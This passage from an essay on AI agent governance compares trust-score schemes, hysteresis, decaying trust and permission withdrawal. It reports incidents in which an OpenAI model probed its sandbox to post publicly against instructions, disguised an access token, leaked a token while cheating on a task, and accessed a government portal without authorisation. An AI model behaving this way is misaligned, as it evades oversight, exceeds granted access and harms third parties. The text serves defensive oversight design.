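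To move up, an agent must score 5 points above the floor of the next tier and stay there for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its score drops below the floor of its current tier. Engineers call this kind of gap *hysteresis*. A thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

Suppose a Supervised agent scores 73, which is in the Trusted range but below the 76 needed for promotion, so it stays Supervised. It then improves to 88 for accuracy, 90 for safety, 70 for consistency, 75 for compliance and 60 for efficiency. Its total is now 22 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 9 = 78, and after 50 actions at that level it becomes Trusted. If its score falls back to 73, it remains Trusted. If its score falls to 70, it becomes Supervised again and needs 76 to return. An agent scoring 73 can therefore have different permissions depending on whether it was already Trusted.

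Two events cause immediate demotion regardless of the total score: the safety score drops below a separate floor, or the system detects a prompt injection. The safety score also depends on human judgement, so if operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, it can be at most 70. When the safety score falls below its floor, the system also reinstalls the last stable version of the agent and alerts the operators. Operators also have an emergency stop that blocks every tool call, typically within seconds.

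AWS is right to make demotion easier than promotion, but 50 actions is a very short record. Promotion depends on the scores at 50 successive actions, and each score covers the previous 50, so the full record is about 100 actions. The coding agent would complete that many in about 70 minutes if each of its tasks were a single action. A hundred clean actions rule out harm rates above about 3%, which is 300 times the company's limit.

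A short window also makes the score noisy. If each part of the score were the share of 50 independent actions that went well, an agent with a true score of 76 would drop below 71 by chance in about one window in 30. At 2,000 actions a day, such a drop would probably happen within a day. The injection check can also raise false alarms. Part of it matches known phrases, so an agent that writes tests for an injection filter might set it off. AWS reports no trial of the design and presents the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template.

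### Trust that fades with disuse

AWS's score changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that does nothing for six months keeps its tier. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), which first appeared in May, instead lets unused trust decay. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops technical standards for the internet. The task force lists it as an individual draft, so no working group has adopted it and it is not a standard. The current version, from September, expires in March 2027.

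Sato scores an agent from 0 to 1 on five qualities: whether its confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it finishes its work, whether it avoids decisions that it later reverses, and whether it adapts after a refusal. Each score starts at 0.5. Without new evidence, a good score drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 to 60 days. If s is the old score and H the half-life, ordinary exponential decay gives the score after t days as:

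0.5 + (s − 0.5) × 2^(−t/H)

In Sato's illustration, an agent has a score of 0.88 for asking for help, with a 45-day half-life. After 45 idle days the score falls to 0.69, and the agent keeps its authority. A low enough score leads only to a recommendation to reduce that authority.

The idea is sensible for unused permissions. If the coding agent hasn't needed its outgoing connection for two months, the company loses almost nothing by closing it. Sato's opening comparison with a human employee is weaker. An unchanged model doesn't lose skills while idle, although its tools, tasks and surroundings may change. A company that records those changes could respond to them directly instead of using elapsed time as a proxy.

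Under the draft, only a person can raise an agent's authority. Operators may automate reductions, but in Sato's current version only at the mildest of three levels of urgency, and the other two always need human approval. This seems backwards, because waiting is most dangerous when the signals are worst. Sato might answer that reducing one agent's authority also cancels credentials that other agents derived from it, so an automatic cut could interrupt a lot of work. A temporary suspension until a person decides would meet most of that objection.

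The draft also has two contradictory rules about bad scores. One prevents any score from rising without new evidence, while the other lets scores below 0.5 rise towards 0.5 over time. If the second rule applied, an agent suspended for bad behaviour could raise its score by doing nothing.

### What one score cannot show

An average can be high even when one of its components is very low. With AWS's weights, an agent that scored 0 on safety and 100 on everything else would have a total of 80, enough to remain Trusted. This is why there is a separate safety floor. Sato also warns against relying on a single number, and forbids using the combined score as the only basis for an automatic change of authority.

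Neither scheme scores dangerous combinations of permissions, and more detailed scores would not solve this, because a score describes what an agent has already done. An agent with access to private data, outside text and an outgoing connection may have an excellent record only because no attacker has yet written a web page that exploits the combination, and its score would not drop before the first such attack.

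AWS's tiers also sort actions by type, such as reading or writing, not by where text comes from or where data can go. Even Probation, the lowest tier, could be unsafe if its two visible tools let an agent read private files and fetch live web pages. Demoting an agent to that tier would leave it with both tools.

An average can also hide the extra harm from using two permissions together. In the earlier invented example, the agent caused 2 harmful events per 10,000 tasks with either permission alone and 12 with both. If only 5% of its tasks used both, its overall rate would be 2.5, well under the company's limit of 5. The company should therefore check each new set of permissions against its list of unsafe combinations, whatever the score, and keep separate records for tasks that use risky permissions together.

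### The model OpenAI withdrew

The most detailed public account of a withdrawal by OpenAI dates from July and concerns the long-running model whose misbehaviour the company's tests had missed. The unreleased model had become known in May for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

In one case the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The sandbox blocked public posting, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result publicly. In the security scanner case, the model disguised an access token to try to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem.

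OpenAI withdrew all internal access to the model, not just the model's network access. It added new tests and monitoring, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. To check the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

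There are reasons to doubt that judgement. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the harm was low partly because the command happened to time out. The replays were also imperfect, because the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

OpenAI restored limited internal access under continued monitoring, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It gave no catch rate or threshold that the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions were. Transformer points out that no law required the withdrawal, and one OpenAI employee said it slowed the company's own research. Transformer also notes that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

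### What rollback leaves behind

OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm because the model had shared a training technique. If it had shared customer records, OpenAI could not have recalled those either.

Withdrawing the coding agent's permission to deploy code also leaves the code it has already deployed in place. After 30 days, the product would contain changes from 60,000 tasks. If one task in 10,000 introduced a harmful change, about six harmful changes would remain. Engineers can reverse a single change, but later changes may depend on it, and reversing a change to a database doesn't necessarily restore deleted records. Similarly, OpenAI's 24-hour rollback of GPT-4o restored an older model but didn't undo what people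 had done on the newer model's advice.

Copied credentials keep working after the agent loses its access. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Shutting down the model would not have stopped a stranger from using the token. Somebody had to cancel the token and any other access a stranger had obtained with it.

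The company may also have come to depend on the agent. Once the agent can deploy alone, managers will find other work for the forty or so engineers who reviewed its changes. A year later those engineers may have left, or may no longer know the code. The burden of withdrawing the permission is then far greater than the 333 hours a day in the original calculation, which raises F and makes people reluctant to act on a weak warning. The company should account for this before it grants the permission, and keep enough reviewers to run at least the most important work without the agent.

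### Preparing to withdraw

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone copies them. If the agent's access expires every hour, a stolen credential stops working within the hour, even if nobody notices the theft for ten days. A separate service has to issue the renewals, because an agent that can renew its own access can keep it indefinitely. Expiry doesn't protect data that a thief has already taken.

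People also need to practise withdrawing access. OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (Infobae, Argentina, 2026) reports that the failure of the automatic stop left people unsure whether to stop the run at all. Lawmakers in New York City proposed compulsory off switches for AI systems the same week that OpenAI published its report. OpenAI already had an off switch but lacked a clear rule for what to do when it failed.

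A simple version of that rule for the coding agent's company would be that if the automatic stop fails, the person on duty stops the agent first and investigates afterwards. A rehearsal should also cover tasks in progress, queued deployments and any other agents the coding agent has started. Once in each stage, engineers could handle a tenth of the deployments themselves for a day to check whether they still can, which would take about 33 hours of work.

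After withdrawing a permission, the company has to keep looking for harm that occurred before the withdrawal. With the ten-day average reporting delay used earlier, an average of about two harmful events are still unreported when the permission ends. If delays are exponentially distributed and every event is eventually reported, that average falls to 0.1 after 30 days. Any harmful event that occurs after the withdrawal is a sign that the company withdrew the wrong permission or did not withdraw enough.

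Waiting for reports isn't enough, because victims may not know they were affected. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found this only on 11 August, in a review of past activity, and told the government on 10 September, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. After the September incident, OpenAI also found other agents that had reached outside services by the same technical route. Reviewers had misread some earlier alerts, taking the agent's failure to obtain the information it was seeking as a sign that its attempt to get out had failed. The coding agent's company should therefore search its logs for the whole period in which a permission was active, including closed alerts.

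If the alarm was false, the company can restore the permission at once, since the agent's record is still good. If the alarm was real, the company should treat restoring the permission as a new expansion and require evidence that the repair works. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would end its September pause only after it confirmed that the gap was closed and testers attacked the system again. OpenAI planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.
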